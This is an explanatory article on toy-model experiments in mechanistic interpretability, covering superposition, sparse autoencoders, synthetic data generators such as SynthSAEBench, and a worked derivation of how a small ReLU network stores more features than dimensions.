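# Toy-model experiments on neural networks: how they isolate mechanisms, how they mislead, and what carries over to large models

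## What a toy-model experiment is and what it can show

In a toy-model experiment, researchers train a small neural network on artificial data generated by a known procedure. The network may have as few as fifteen parameters (adjustable numbers) or as many as tens of thousands, while a large language model has billions. The data can be lists of random numbers, most of them zero, or every possible sum in clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Researchers design the experiment to study one phenomenon and keep it simple enough to check what the network learned against the right answer. Much of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it.

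The term also has looser uses. A 2026 blog post, *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, also counts work on language models given simplified tasks and work with special-purpose networks on natural data. In the second kind, a good fit suggests that the data share the network's built-in structure. The narrow sense of the term covers only work where the network and the data are both simple, because only then does the experimenter know everything about the setting.

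### No answer key for a large model

Nobody has a list of the properties that a large language model tracks internally. A researcher can record every number inside the model as it processes a sentence and find a component that becomes active on contracts and court rulings, but cannot look up whether that component represents legal language.

Plausible interpretations sometimes turn out to be false. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that one common method is especially prone to this. The method looks for what the inputs that most activate a component have in common, and it often yields a convincing explanation even for an arbitrary combination of neurons. In one study they cite, people who labelled directions inside BERT, an early language model, gave the same directions very different meanings depending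 on which dataset the example sentences came from.

Not knowing the answer also makes it harder to build interpretability tools. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the "true features" of a language model are unknown, so researchers score their tools by proxies, such as how well a simple classifier can identify the language of a text from a few of the tool's outputs. If a proxy ranks tools wrongly, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements.

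A toy experiment avoids the problem because the researcher writes down the answer first and then generates the data from it.

### The basic terms

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. An activation is the number a neuron outputs for one input. For example, a neuron in an image classifier might output 0 for a photograph of a lake and 7 for one of a dog. The activations of a layer form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

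A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as a left-facing curve in an image or the fact that a passage is in German. The word has no settled definition for natural data. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper behind much of the toy-model work in interpretability, but did not commit firmly to any. Synthetic data avoids this problem because its features are the variables the researcher uses to generate it. This is also the first way in which toy networks may differ from real ones.

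A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the activations of a layer. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that encode words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives approximately the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty.

A representation is linear if every feature has its own direction and the layer's activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. For features with strengths x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, …, the vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. An image with a strong curve and a faint patch of red would give a large multiple of the curve direction plus a small multiple of the red direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent their features this way. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish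 a weak version, that some features are linear, from a strong version, that all of them are. They find good support for the weak version, but other researchers have shown that the strong version is false for some models.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties, like the neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is then −0.5, so when one feature is fully active, the other two read −0.5 instead of 0. This false signal is called interference. If the network treats negative readings as zero and only one feature is active at a time, the interference has no effect. If two features are fully active together, each lowers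 the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. Superposition therefore works better for features that are rarely active.

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* argues against conflating polysemanticity, which researchers observe, with superposition, which is one explanation of it. The essay gives the counterexample of a four-neuron network that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. Its neurons respond to the sum or the difference of the two, so an observer who varies x and y separately will find that each neuron responds to both. But the network has only two features for its four neurons, and nothing is in superposition.

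A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling superposed features apart. It is a separate small network that takes a layer's activation vector a and computes

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc), then â = W_dec f + b_dec,

where σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, the W's are matrices of learned weights and the b's are learned offsets. The entries of f are called latents, and there are usually far more of them than the layer has dimensions. Training pushes the rebuilt vector â towards a while only a few latents are active at once. The hope is that each latent's direction, a column of W_dec, will coincide with the direction of one feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, 32 for every dimension of the layer, and let between 80 and 320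 of them be active on average.

### Generator and separator

Two terms, neither of them established, help describe a toy experiment. The generator is the rule that makes the data from known features. The separator is whatever has to tell those features apart again, which may be the trained network itself, an SAE, or a probe (a simple classifier that predicts one property from the activations).

In *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), for example, the generator has 16,384 features, each with a direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, it selects the active features, about 34 on average, draws a strength for each, and adds up their directions weighted by strength. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) receives only the sum and is used to separate it into features. Because the researcher has both the original directions and the SAE's latents, they can count how many match.

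In the 2022 superposition experiment, by contrast, the generator supplies the features unmixed, and a small network has to compress them into fewer dimensions than there are features and then reconstruct them. The researcher knows the features in advance, but training determines the direction that represents each one, and the finding is how those directions are arranged. In both designs the ground truth is whatever the experimenter put in, so it is useful to identify exactly what that was when interpreting any toy experiment.

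### What researchers use toy models for

One use of a toy model is to show that a mechanism can occur. Before 2022, superposition was a conjectured explanation for polysemantic neurons, and Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration of it in a neural network. The conjecture could be true only if networks were capable of superposition, and a single small network was enough to show that this was possible.

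A toy-model experiment can also explain when the mechanism occurs, which requires training a series of networks under different conditions. In the superposition work, researchers mainly varied how rarely each feature was active.

Researchers also use toy models to test tools rather than to learn about the network itself. Sharkey and colleagues cite a tool that traces a model's behaviour to its internal components. Its developers checked it on a simple model that implemented a known algorithm. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their own benchmark as a lower-bound test. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume linear representation, which the benchmark guarantees by construction, so an SAE design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real language model.

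Passing the test shows little, since a real model may be harder in ways the generator leaves out. Failing it is strong evidence against a method only if the toy is easier than a real model, and a generator can accidentally make it harder. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks tended to give features that occur together directions nearly at right angles, which limits the interference between them. An SAE doesn't get that benefit when the generator draws its directions at random.

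### What the small scale buys

Knowing the right answer in advance lets researchers detect failures that other measures miss. Korznikov and colleagues made synthetic activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some active far more often than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all among the most frequent, and the fourth found 43%. On a real language model, a researcher could have measured the 71% but not the share of true features found, because the true features aren't known.

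When a task is small enough to list in full, the researcher can also work out the best score any learner could achieve. Ootani (2026) did this in *Small Enough to Know Everything* for addition tables in which the sums wrap around, like hours on a clock. The best possible test score was 71% when one row of the table was withheld from training and 14% when three were. A network that scores 14% with three rows withheld has learned everything it could, but it would look like a failure to a researcher who didn't know the limit.

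A second advantage is that the researcher can change one variable without changing the others. This is nearly impossible in natural text, because rare words are also longer, more technical and more common in certain kinds of document, so comparing rare and common words mixes all of these differences. In a generator, rarity is a single number that the researcher can set. Ootani took the idea further with tasks in which each of the two numbers in a sum has its own code. The construction changes how far the two codes disagree but provably keeps the frequency of every symbol the same. In 60 runs, the network began to generalize later when the codes disagreed more (a rank correlation of 0.77), and symbol frequency could not be the reason.

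Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can train them many times. This matters because training starts from random weights and chance affects the outcome. In Ootani's setting, changing only the environment in which the computer does its rounding changed whether the network generalized for 16–19% of random starts, while the overall success rate stayed statistically the same. A single run in that setting is therefore weak evidence, and the success rate across many runs is the meaningful result. Researchers also repeat training to find the best solution, so a reader should check why the runs were repeated. For some of their figures, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest error. That network may differ from what training usually produces, though they report that the typical solutions were often similar.

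Some toy models are simple enough to solve on paper. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare them to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, from which physicists draw intuitions about far messier systems. Their leading example is the deep linear network, f(x) = W_L … W₂W₁x, a stack of matrices with every nonlinear step removed. For suitable starting weights and simplified inputs, the equations of training have an exact solution, which shows that the network learns the components of its task one after another, strongest first. An exact solution also explains why a pattern occurs, and researchers can use it to decide what to look for in other networks. Ordinary nonlinear networks do often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. But removing the nonlinear steps removes much of what makes networks useful. Some solvable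 models keep those steps, though Simon and colleagues concede that each covers only part of the learning process and that no common framework joins them.

### How strong a conclusion can be

Researchers who report a toy-model result may be claiming that a phenomenon can happen, that it happens under stated conditions, or that it happens in large models. They often shift from one claim to another, although each needs different evidence.

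One clean example is enough to show that something can happen, provided the researcher has ruled out other explanations for it. Showing that it happens under stated conditions requires a sweep across those conditions with enough repetitions at each, and the result holds for the generator that produced the data. If every feature in the data was independent of every other, the finding is about independent features. Showing that it happens in large models requires evidence from large models. Researchers can use a toy experiment to decide what to look for there, and it can make a discovery less surprising, but no amount of further work on the toy model can replace that evidence.

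Elhage and colleagues noted that their toy models were neural networks too, so some neural networks do behave this way under some conditions, but they found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." They guessed that superposition itself, and the division into neurons with one meaning and neurons with several, were likely to carry over. They were much less sure about the geometric patterns and the course of learning.

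Toy-model results call for caution partly because the data are simplified and the networks are small. Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, observe that natural data have structure at many scales, with categories inside categories, and that the synthetic datasets used to evaluate interpretability methods typically lack it. Researchers can test the effect of network size directly. Ootani took three regularities found in networks of 12,000 parameters, fixed the criteria for success in advance, and trained 360 new networks with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters. The ceiling on attainable scores held at every size, and so did the link between conflicting codes and late generalization. The third regularity, that a moderate penalty on large weights works best, did not reappear even at 12,000 parameters once the training procedure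 was the same throughout. All 360 networks learned from tasks small enough to list in full, so the two successes are evidence about larger networks only on toy data.

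## Making synthetic data with known features

Every choice in writing a generator is an assumption about the world. Researchers usually start from the simplest assumptions and add structure when they suspect it matters.

### Independent sparse features

In the synthetic data that Elhage and colleagues used, each of the n features has a strength xᵢ that is zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The features are independent. With 20 features and S = 0.95, each feature is active with probability p = 0.05, so a sample has one active feature on average. About 36% of samples have no active features, 38% have exactly one and 26% have two or more. Any particular pair of features is active together in only 0.25% of samples.

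Sparsity is the easiest of the assumptions to defend. Most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King. Elhage and colleagues also assumed that there are more useful features than neurons and that features differ in importance. In this setup, importance is set in the training loss, Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², rather than in the data. Here x′ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of xᵢ, and a larger Iᵢ means that errors on feature i add more to the loss. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same basic setup but gives all features equal importance, so the loss gives no reason to keep one feature over another.

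When feature strengths are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, one active feature in ten has a strength below 0.1, which is hard to tell from zero once interference is present. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead draws strengths from a shifted exponential distribution, which adds a random amount, usually small and occasionally large, to a fixed minimum. Setting that minimum above zero makes every active feature clearly distinguishable from an inactive one.

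The assumption that features occur independently is the one least true of natural data. A passage that mentions a goalkeeper is more likely than others to mention a penalty, and a picture with fur probably also has eyes.

### Unequal frequency, correlation and hierarchy

The simplest addition is to make some features more common than others. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, Zipf's law, and generators often use the same form by setting pᵢ proportional to i^(−α), where i is the feature's rank. The tenth feature is then a tenth as common as the first when α = 1, and about a third as common when α = 0.5.

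Correlation takes more thought because features can depend on one another in many ways. Elhage and colleagues tried two extremes. In a correlated set, a single random draw makes the features either all zero or all active, though their strengths still vary separately. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature can be active at a time.

Hierarchy is a one-way dependence between features. Every golden retriever is a dog, but most dogs are not golden retrievers, so a generator with hierarchy allows a child feature to be active only when its parent is. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows that this rule can change what an SAE learns. Its test used four features at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions, without superposition. One feature was active 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly. When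 one of the rare features could be active only alongside the common one, the latents for those two no longer matched them. When both features were active, the SAE could still reconstruct the input perfectly with one latent instead of two, and its training favored using fewer latents.

According to *Tree SAE* (2026), a child feature can be active only when its parent is active, but this condition is not enough to establish that one feature is the parent of another. Any feature that is active very often will satisfy it as the "parent" of many unrelated features. A generator that uses only this rule reproduces how a hierarchy affects co-occurrence but leaves out whatever else makes a dog a kind of animal.

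### The SynthSAEBench generator

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench because most earlier generators either had fewer than ten independent features or were designed for a single paper, which made results hard to compare. Their generator combines all the properties above and makes each sample in five steps.

It begins with one random number gᵢ per feature. Each gᵢ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, but the numbers are correlated:

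g = Fε + √δ ⊙ η.

ε is a short list of random numbers shared by all features, F holds each feature's weight on each shared number, η holds a separate random number for each feature, and δ scales η so that the variance is 1 (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry). Two features with similar weights in F tend to get high values together. This method takes much less memory than storing a separate correlation for each of the 134 million pairs.

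A threshold then turns the numbers into on and off. Feature i is active if gᵢ > τᵢ, where

τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

is the point on the bell curve that a random draw exceeds with probability pᵢ. For a feature that should be active 10% of the time, τᵢ is 1.28. The threshold keeps the frequency of each feature where the researcher set it, whatever the correlations are.

Each active feature then gets a strength cᵢ = max(0, μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ), where μᵢ and σᵢ are that feature's own mean and spread, and εᵢ is a newly drawn random number.

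The fourth step applies the hierarchy. If a parent is inactive, this step sets its children's strengths to zero. If several mutually exclusive siblings are active, such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal", it keeps one at random. It then multiplies the remaining child's strength by c_parent/μ_parent, so that "dog" tends to be strong when "animal" is strong.

The last step adds up the directions:

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b,

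where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length 1, and b is a constant offset.

The fourth step removes activity, so children would end up rarer than intended. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compensate by raising a child's sampling probability to

(pᵢ/p_parent) × (1 + Σ pⱼ/p_parent),

where the sum runs over its mutually exclusive siblings. The first factor makes up for the samples in which the parent is inactive and the second for the contests a child loses to a sibling. The correction is approximate, since it assumes that siblings are independent.

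The standard setting, described earlier, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on average (an L0 of 34). Before the hierarchy applies, the features' frequencies fall from 0.4 to 0.0005 along a power law with α = 0.5, and mean strengths fall from 5 to 4. The hierarchy consists of 128 trees, in which every parent has four mutually exclusive children and the lowest level is three steps below the root. Each tree therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, for a total of 10,880. The other 5,504 features have no parent or child.

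With 25 shared numbers and weights of about 0.1, the first step typically gives two features a correlation of only about 0.05, positive or negative, so most of the dependence in the data comes from the trees. The trees affect only which features are active and how strongly. The feature directions start out random, and a short optimization then pushes them apart, so the direction for "dog" is no closer to the one for "animal" than to the one for "music".

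### One sample by hand

A small synthetic dataset might have four features in three dimensions. "Animal" is active in 20% of samples, its mutually exclusive children "dog" and "bird" in 10% and 5%, and the unrelated feature "music" in 10%. Their directions are (1, 0, 0) for animal, (0, 1, 0) for dog, (0, 0, 1) for bird and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for music. Music's direction has to overlap with at least one of the others because only three directions can be mutually perpendicular in three dimensions.

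The correction raises the sampling probability of dog to (0.1/0.2) × (1 + 0.05/0.2) = 0.625 and that of bird to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. The thresholds are then 0.84 for animal, −0.32 for dog, 0.32 for bird and 1.28 for music.

| | Animal | Dog | Bird | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw g | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Threshold τ | 0.84 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| Strength drawn | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0 |
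| After parent check | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0 |
| After sibling contest | 6.0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After scaling by parent | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |

Animal has a mean strength of 5 and a sampled strength of 6, so dog's strength is scaled by 6/5, to 5.4. Without the offset, the activation is 6.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 5.4 × (0, 1, 0) = (6, 5.4, 0). If the draw for animal had been 0.5, animal and its two children would all have been zero, and the sample would have been empty.

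An SAE receives only the vector (6, 5.4, 0). Taking its dot product with each feature's direction gives 6 for animal, 5.4 for dog, 0 for bird and 3.6 for music, even though music isn't active. The overlaps are smaller in the benchmark, where a feature's direction has an average dot product of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour's. A feature with strength 6 would therefore give that neighbour a false reading of 0.9, but each reading sums the contributions of 34 active features instead of two.

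The correction can also be checked by hand. If the siblings' draws are independent, dog remains in 0.625 × (1 − 0.375/2), or 51%, of the samples with an animal. That is 10.2% of all samples, against a target of 10%. For bird, the figure is 5.2%, against a target of 5%.

### Data on a hidden surface

A list of features is of little use for studying how quickly a network learns or how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Those questions require a realistic relation between inputs and labels. In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019) drew on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but nearly every setting of those pixels is meaningless noise. The images that look like digits lie on a surface (a manifold) estimated to have about 14 dimensions.

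Their hidden manifold model generates inputs as

X = f(CF/√D).

Each row of C holds the D random coordinates of one example on the surface, F holds D fixed patterns across the pixels, and f is a nonlinear function that bends the flat surface. A network with random weights computes each label from the example's coordinates in C, so the label depends only on where the example lies on the surface.

Goldt and colleagues compared the hidden manifold model with an older design, in which every pixel is independent noise and a random "teacher" network labels the full input. They trained pairs of networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. The two networks in a pair disagreed on test images about as often as they made errors, but the larger the networks were, the more they disagreed on random noise. Pairs trained on the older kind of data, if large enough, learned the same function everywhere.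 Training on that data also stalled for long periods, which didn't happen with MNIST. The hidden manifold model reproduced both MNIST behaviours.

The comparison is convincing because they also tested the two ingredients separately. Inputs on a surface with labels computed from all the pixels behaved like the older design, and so did noise inputs labelled by a network that had learned MNIST. Only the two ingredients together produced the match. They expect other generators to work equally well, so the match is not evidence that digits arise in this particular way. This generator has the advantage that, when the inputs and the surface have very many dimensions, exact equations describe the course of learning. The function f enters these equations only through three averages.

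The hidden manifold model is a poor choice for studying which direction represents which feature. Its coordinates follow the same bell curve in every direction, so rotated coordinates describe the inputs equally well, and an interpretability tool has no preferred set of axes to find.

### Grammars and hidden states

For sequences such as text, the known object is often a hidden symbol or state. A probabilistic context-free grammar starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with strings of other symbols, choosing at random among fixed rules. Only the final string is visible. The Random Hierarchy Model, as *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) defines it, is a regular version in which every symbol has the same number of rules and every rule produces a string of the same length. If each level has three symbols and each symbol has two rules producing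 pairs, six of the nine possible pairs occur and the other three are ungrammatical. With three rules per symbol, all nine pairs would occur and the visible string would be unconstrained.

Because the researcher knows the rules, they can use an exact algorithm to compute the best possible guess about every hidden symbol and compare a network's guesses with it. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) makes the task harder by mixing rules that produce two symbols with rules that produce three. Two levels of rules then give strings of four to nine symbols, and a symbol's position no longer reveals which phrase it belongs to.

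Grammars are useful for studying nested structure, including whether nesting causes a mechanism seen in real language models. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) tests this by training identical language models on two artificial corpora with closely matched surface statistics. One corpus comes from a grammar, and the other from a process in which each word depends only on the few before it. The paper then compares these models with OLMo-1B, which was trained on real text. If a mechanism develops on only one corpus, the nesting is the likely reason.

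A hidden Markov model is simpler. It moves among a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process with three states that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle stands can hold only a belief, a probability η for each state. After symbol x the belief becomes

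η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other one, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Starting from one third for each state, a 1 rules out that the process has just emitted its fixed 0. It was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. A second 1 settles the matter: the first was the fixed 1 and the second the random bit, so a 0 comes next.

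The ground truth here is the belief an ideal observer would hold. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on a different three-state process whose possible beliefs form a fractal pattern. They found the same fractal on a plane in the last layer's 64-dimensional activations. On another process, where different beliefs often lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, distances between the network's activations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between predictions (R² = 0.31). This kind of generator is useful for studying what information a network tracks as it processes a sequence, but not for studying superposition, since a few hidden states fit easily into 64 dimensions.

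### Nobody knows the right settings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the amount of superposition, because nobody knows these values for a language model. They could match some other properties, such as the average length of the activations, which is 28 in SynthSAEBench, as in one layer of the small language model Pythia-160m.

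The benchmark's amount of superposition is based on an estimate. If N features point in random directions in D dimensions, the overlap between a feature and its closest neighbour grows roughly as √(ln N / D). By this estimate, the benchmark has about as much overlap as a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The billion is a guess, but because the overlap depends on the logarithm of N, a guess that is wrong by a factor of 100 changes the overlap by only 10–12%. The assumption that directions are random is more doubtful, since related features in real language models tend to cluster.

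Feature correlations have no such basis in measurement. An example in the SAELens documentation, *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, gives 70% of feature pairs a correlation between 0.3 and 0.8, while the typical value in SynthSAEBench, which extends the SAELens software library, is around 0.05.

One remedy is to vary the doubtful settings and see which conclusions still hold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this and found that the broad ranking of SAE designs stayed the same, which is good evidence for the ranking within the range they tried. But varying the settings can't show whether a conclusion holds for data with a kind of structure that the generator lacks.

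Another remedy is to take the dependence between features from real data. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the" and "of". Each sample is a list of ones and zeros recording which of these words occur in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. The features are known exactly, and their frequencies and correlations come from the text.

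They trained the same kind of network that Elhage and colleagues had used to compress and reconstruct its input, and found that interference could help. One of their networks could hardly reconstruct the word "Beatles" when given it alone. It did much better when the input also contained words that often appear with "Beatles", such as the band members' surnames, because the related words had overlapping directions and contributed to the right answer. This happened in 81% of the test samples containing "Beatles". An experiment with the standard generator could not have found this, because interference between independent features can only be noise. The data is more realistic, but words in a passage are only a stand-in for the features of a language model, which also include grammar and tone.

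### When the generator's variables are the wrong units

A second difficulty is that, even with perfect settings, some features on the researcher's list may be impossible to tell apart in the data. Suppose a parent feature and its only child are always active together with equal strength x. Their contribution to the activation is xW₁ + xW₂ = x(W₁ + W₂), the same as that of a single feature with direction W₁ + W₂. No method could recover two features from such data, and one that correctly found the single feature would be marked wrong when scored against the researcher's list.

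If the strengths of two features vary separately, the data contain two directions, but a network without room for both may still merge them. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with room for only one of two correlated features, a and b, stored their combination (a + b)/√2 and dropped their difference.

Features that often occur together, but not always, leave more room for argument. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* argues that an SAE's sparsity penalty may push it to learn common combinations, since one latent can then do the work of two. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, derives the point at which merging pays for one simple generator. A family has k active children, each with a part of its own of size α besides what they share, and the SAE pays a penalty λ for every active latent. A single shared latent is cheaper than k separate ones when

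λ > α²k/(k − 1).

The formula follows if k separate latents incur a penalty of kλ and reconstruct perfectly, while a shared one incurs λ plus an error of α² per child. With α = 0.5, merging two children lowers the total once λ exceeds 0.5, and merging five lowers it once λ exceeds about 0.31. The best description of the same data therefore depends on the penalty per latent, and the generator's list of features gives the lowest total only on one side of the threshold.

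The blog post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reported that SAEs learned combinations of features instead of the true features. After readers analysed the first of its two datasets, an author conceded in the discussion of the post that the true features in it were "not the ones that I wanted them to be". The SAE had not made the reported error on that dataset.

Another approach defines the true features as those a network uses. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, another blog post, calls for features that researchers could recognize from the model's weights, without the full dataset. This definition doesn't apply to SynthSAEBench, where no network uses the activations. It does apply when a network performs a task, and the resulting features can differ from the generator's list. Prieto and colleagues trained a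 small network to predict the direction of one American city from another, such as north-west. The input treated the 1,000 cities as unrelated symbols, so the obvious list of features had one entry per city. The network instead learned something close to a map. A linear probe fitted on some of the cities could predict the coordinates of the others (R² = 0.98). When the researchers kept only the directions that encoded the two coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed those directions and kept everything else, it fell to 22%, about what guessing among four compass directions would give. Networks trained on modular addition likewise represent separate numbers as positions on circles.

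## A complete experiment: how a small network stores more features than it has dimensions

The network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compress n features into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, has one matrix of weights, W, with m rows and n columns, and one bias (a learned offset) per feature. It compresses the input x to m numbers, h = Wx, and then rebuilds it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

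ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. The same matrix does the compressing and, transposed, the rebuilding, so each feature has only one direction, and the researcher can read it straight from the weights. For a single feature the formula becomes

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference.

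Training minimizes the importance-weighted squared error, Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², on independent features that are mostly zero. The control is a linear model, x′ = WᵀWx + b, which differs only in lacking the ReLU. Researchers already knew that a linear network trained this way keeps only the m most useful directions in its input, much as principal component analysis does. If the ReLU network represents more than m features, the ReLU must be the reason.

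Two numbers describe how the network stores each feature i. The length |Wᵢ| is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. The sum of (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)² over all other features j, where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, measures how much the other features overlap with feature i. The sum is 0 if they are all at right angles to feature i. If it is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate feature i's direction as strongly as feature i itself does.

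### The first result

The first networks had 20 features and 5 dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so an error on the last counted about 1/900 as much as an error on the first. However sparse the features were, the linear model kept the five most important ones at right angles to one another and output the average value for each of the other fifteen.

The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them. It first added less important features, arranging them in pairs with exactly opposite directions, while the most important features each kept their own dimension. At high sparsity, every feature shared dimensions with others. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed essentially the same pattern.

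An even smaller version, with five features and only two dimensions, is easy to picture. With no sparsity, the network represents the two most important features at right angles and ignores the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two opposite pairs that form a cross. At 90%, it represents all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

### Two features in one dimension

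A little algebra is enough to show the trade-off behind these results in the case of two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, and an active feature has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so each feature has a mean of p/2 and a mean square of p/3.

One option is to drop a feature. With W = [1, 0], the network reproduces the first feature perfectly and can only output a constant for the second. The best constant is the second feature's mean, so the expected squared error is that feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

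The other option is to store the two features in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], with both biases at zero. The single stored number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is exactly right because the ReLU changes the second from −0.6 to 0. If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, the outputs are 0.2 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.4. In general, each error equals the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller strength averages 1/6 when both features are active, which happens with probability p², so the expected total squared error is 2 × p²/6 = p²/3.

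| p | Both active | Cost of dropping one | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.111 | 0.163 |

Sharing gives a lower loss when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, or p < 4/7 (about 0.57). Allowing the weights to grow slightly beyond 1 raises the threshold to about 0.58. The difference is large for rare features because a dropped feature causes an error whenever it is active, while a shared one causes an error only when the other feature is active too.

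Without a ReLU, the linear control leaves the reading of −0.6 in its output, so each feature disturbs the other every time it is active. With weights of 1 and −1 and the best biases, sharing gives exactly twice the loss of dropping a feature, at every value of p. Shrinking the weights to about ±0.71 makes the two losses equal, but no choice of weights gives sharing the lower loss.

The exact threshold depends on the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the same case with features that are either on or off. Sharing then gives a loss of 2p², compared with p for dropping a feature and always guessing zero, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. If the network can guess the mean instead, the loss from dropping falls to p − p² and the threshold falls to 1/3. In the same example, the best linear readout of h explains half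 of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are, while the ReLU readout approaches 100% as they become rarer. A linear probe's poor performance therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

### Interference the ReLU can remove

With more features, it helps to sort the loss by how many are active at once. If Lₖ is the contribution of inputs with k active features, the total is

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + pⁿLₙ.

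For very small p the first two terms dominate. L₀ only penalizes positive biases, since the output for an empty input should be zero, so the choice of directions depends mainly on L₁. Elhage and colleagues give its form for a feature that is active at full strength:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the loss from interference between them. The linear model has almost the same two terms, but its second term is Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², so every overlap, positive or negative, adds to the loss. In the ReLU network, a negative overlap adds no loss as long as only one feature is active. This is why opposite pairs, whose only overlap is −1, are the first arrangement to appear.

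A negative bias extends the range of overlaps that cause no error. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of +0.31, while the others have an overlap of −0.81. A bias of −0.31 would remove the positive false readings, but it would also take 0.31 off every true reading. Training produces a slightly negative bias and adjusts the lengths of the directions to compensate.

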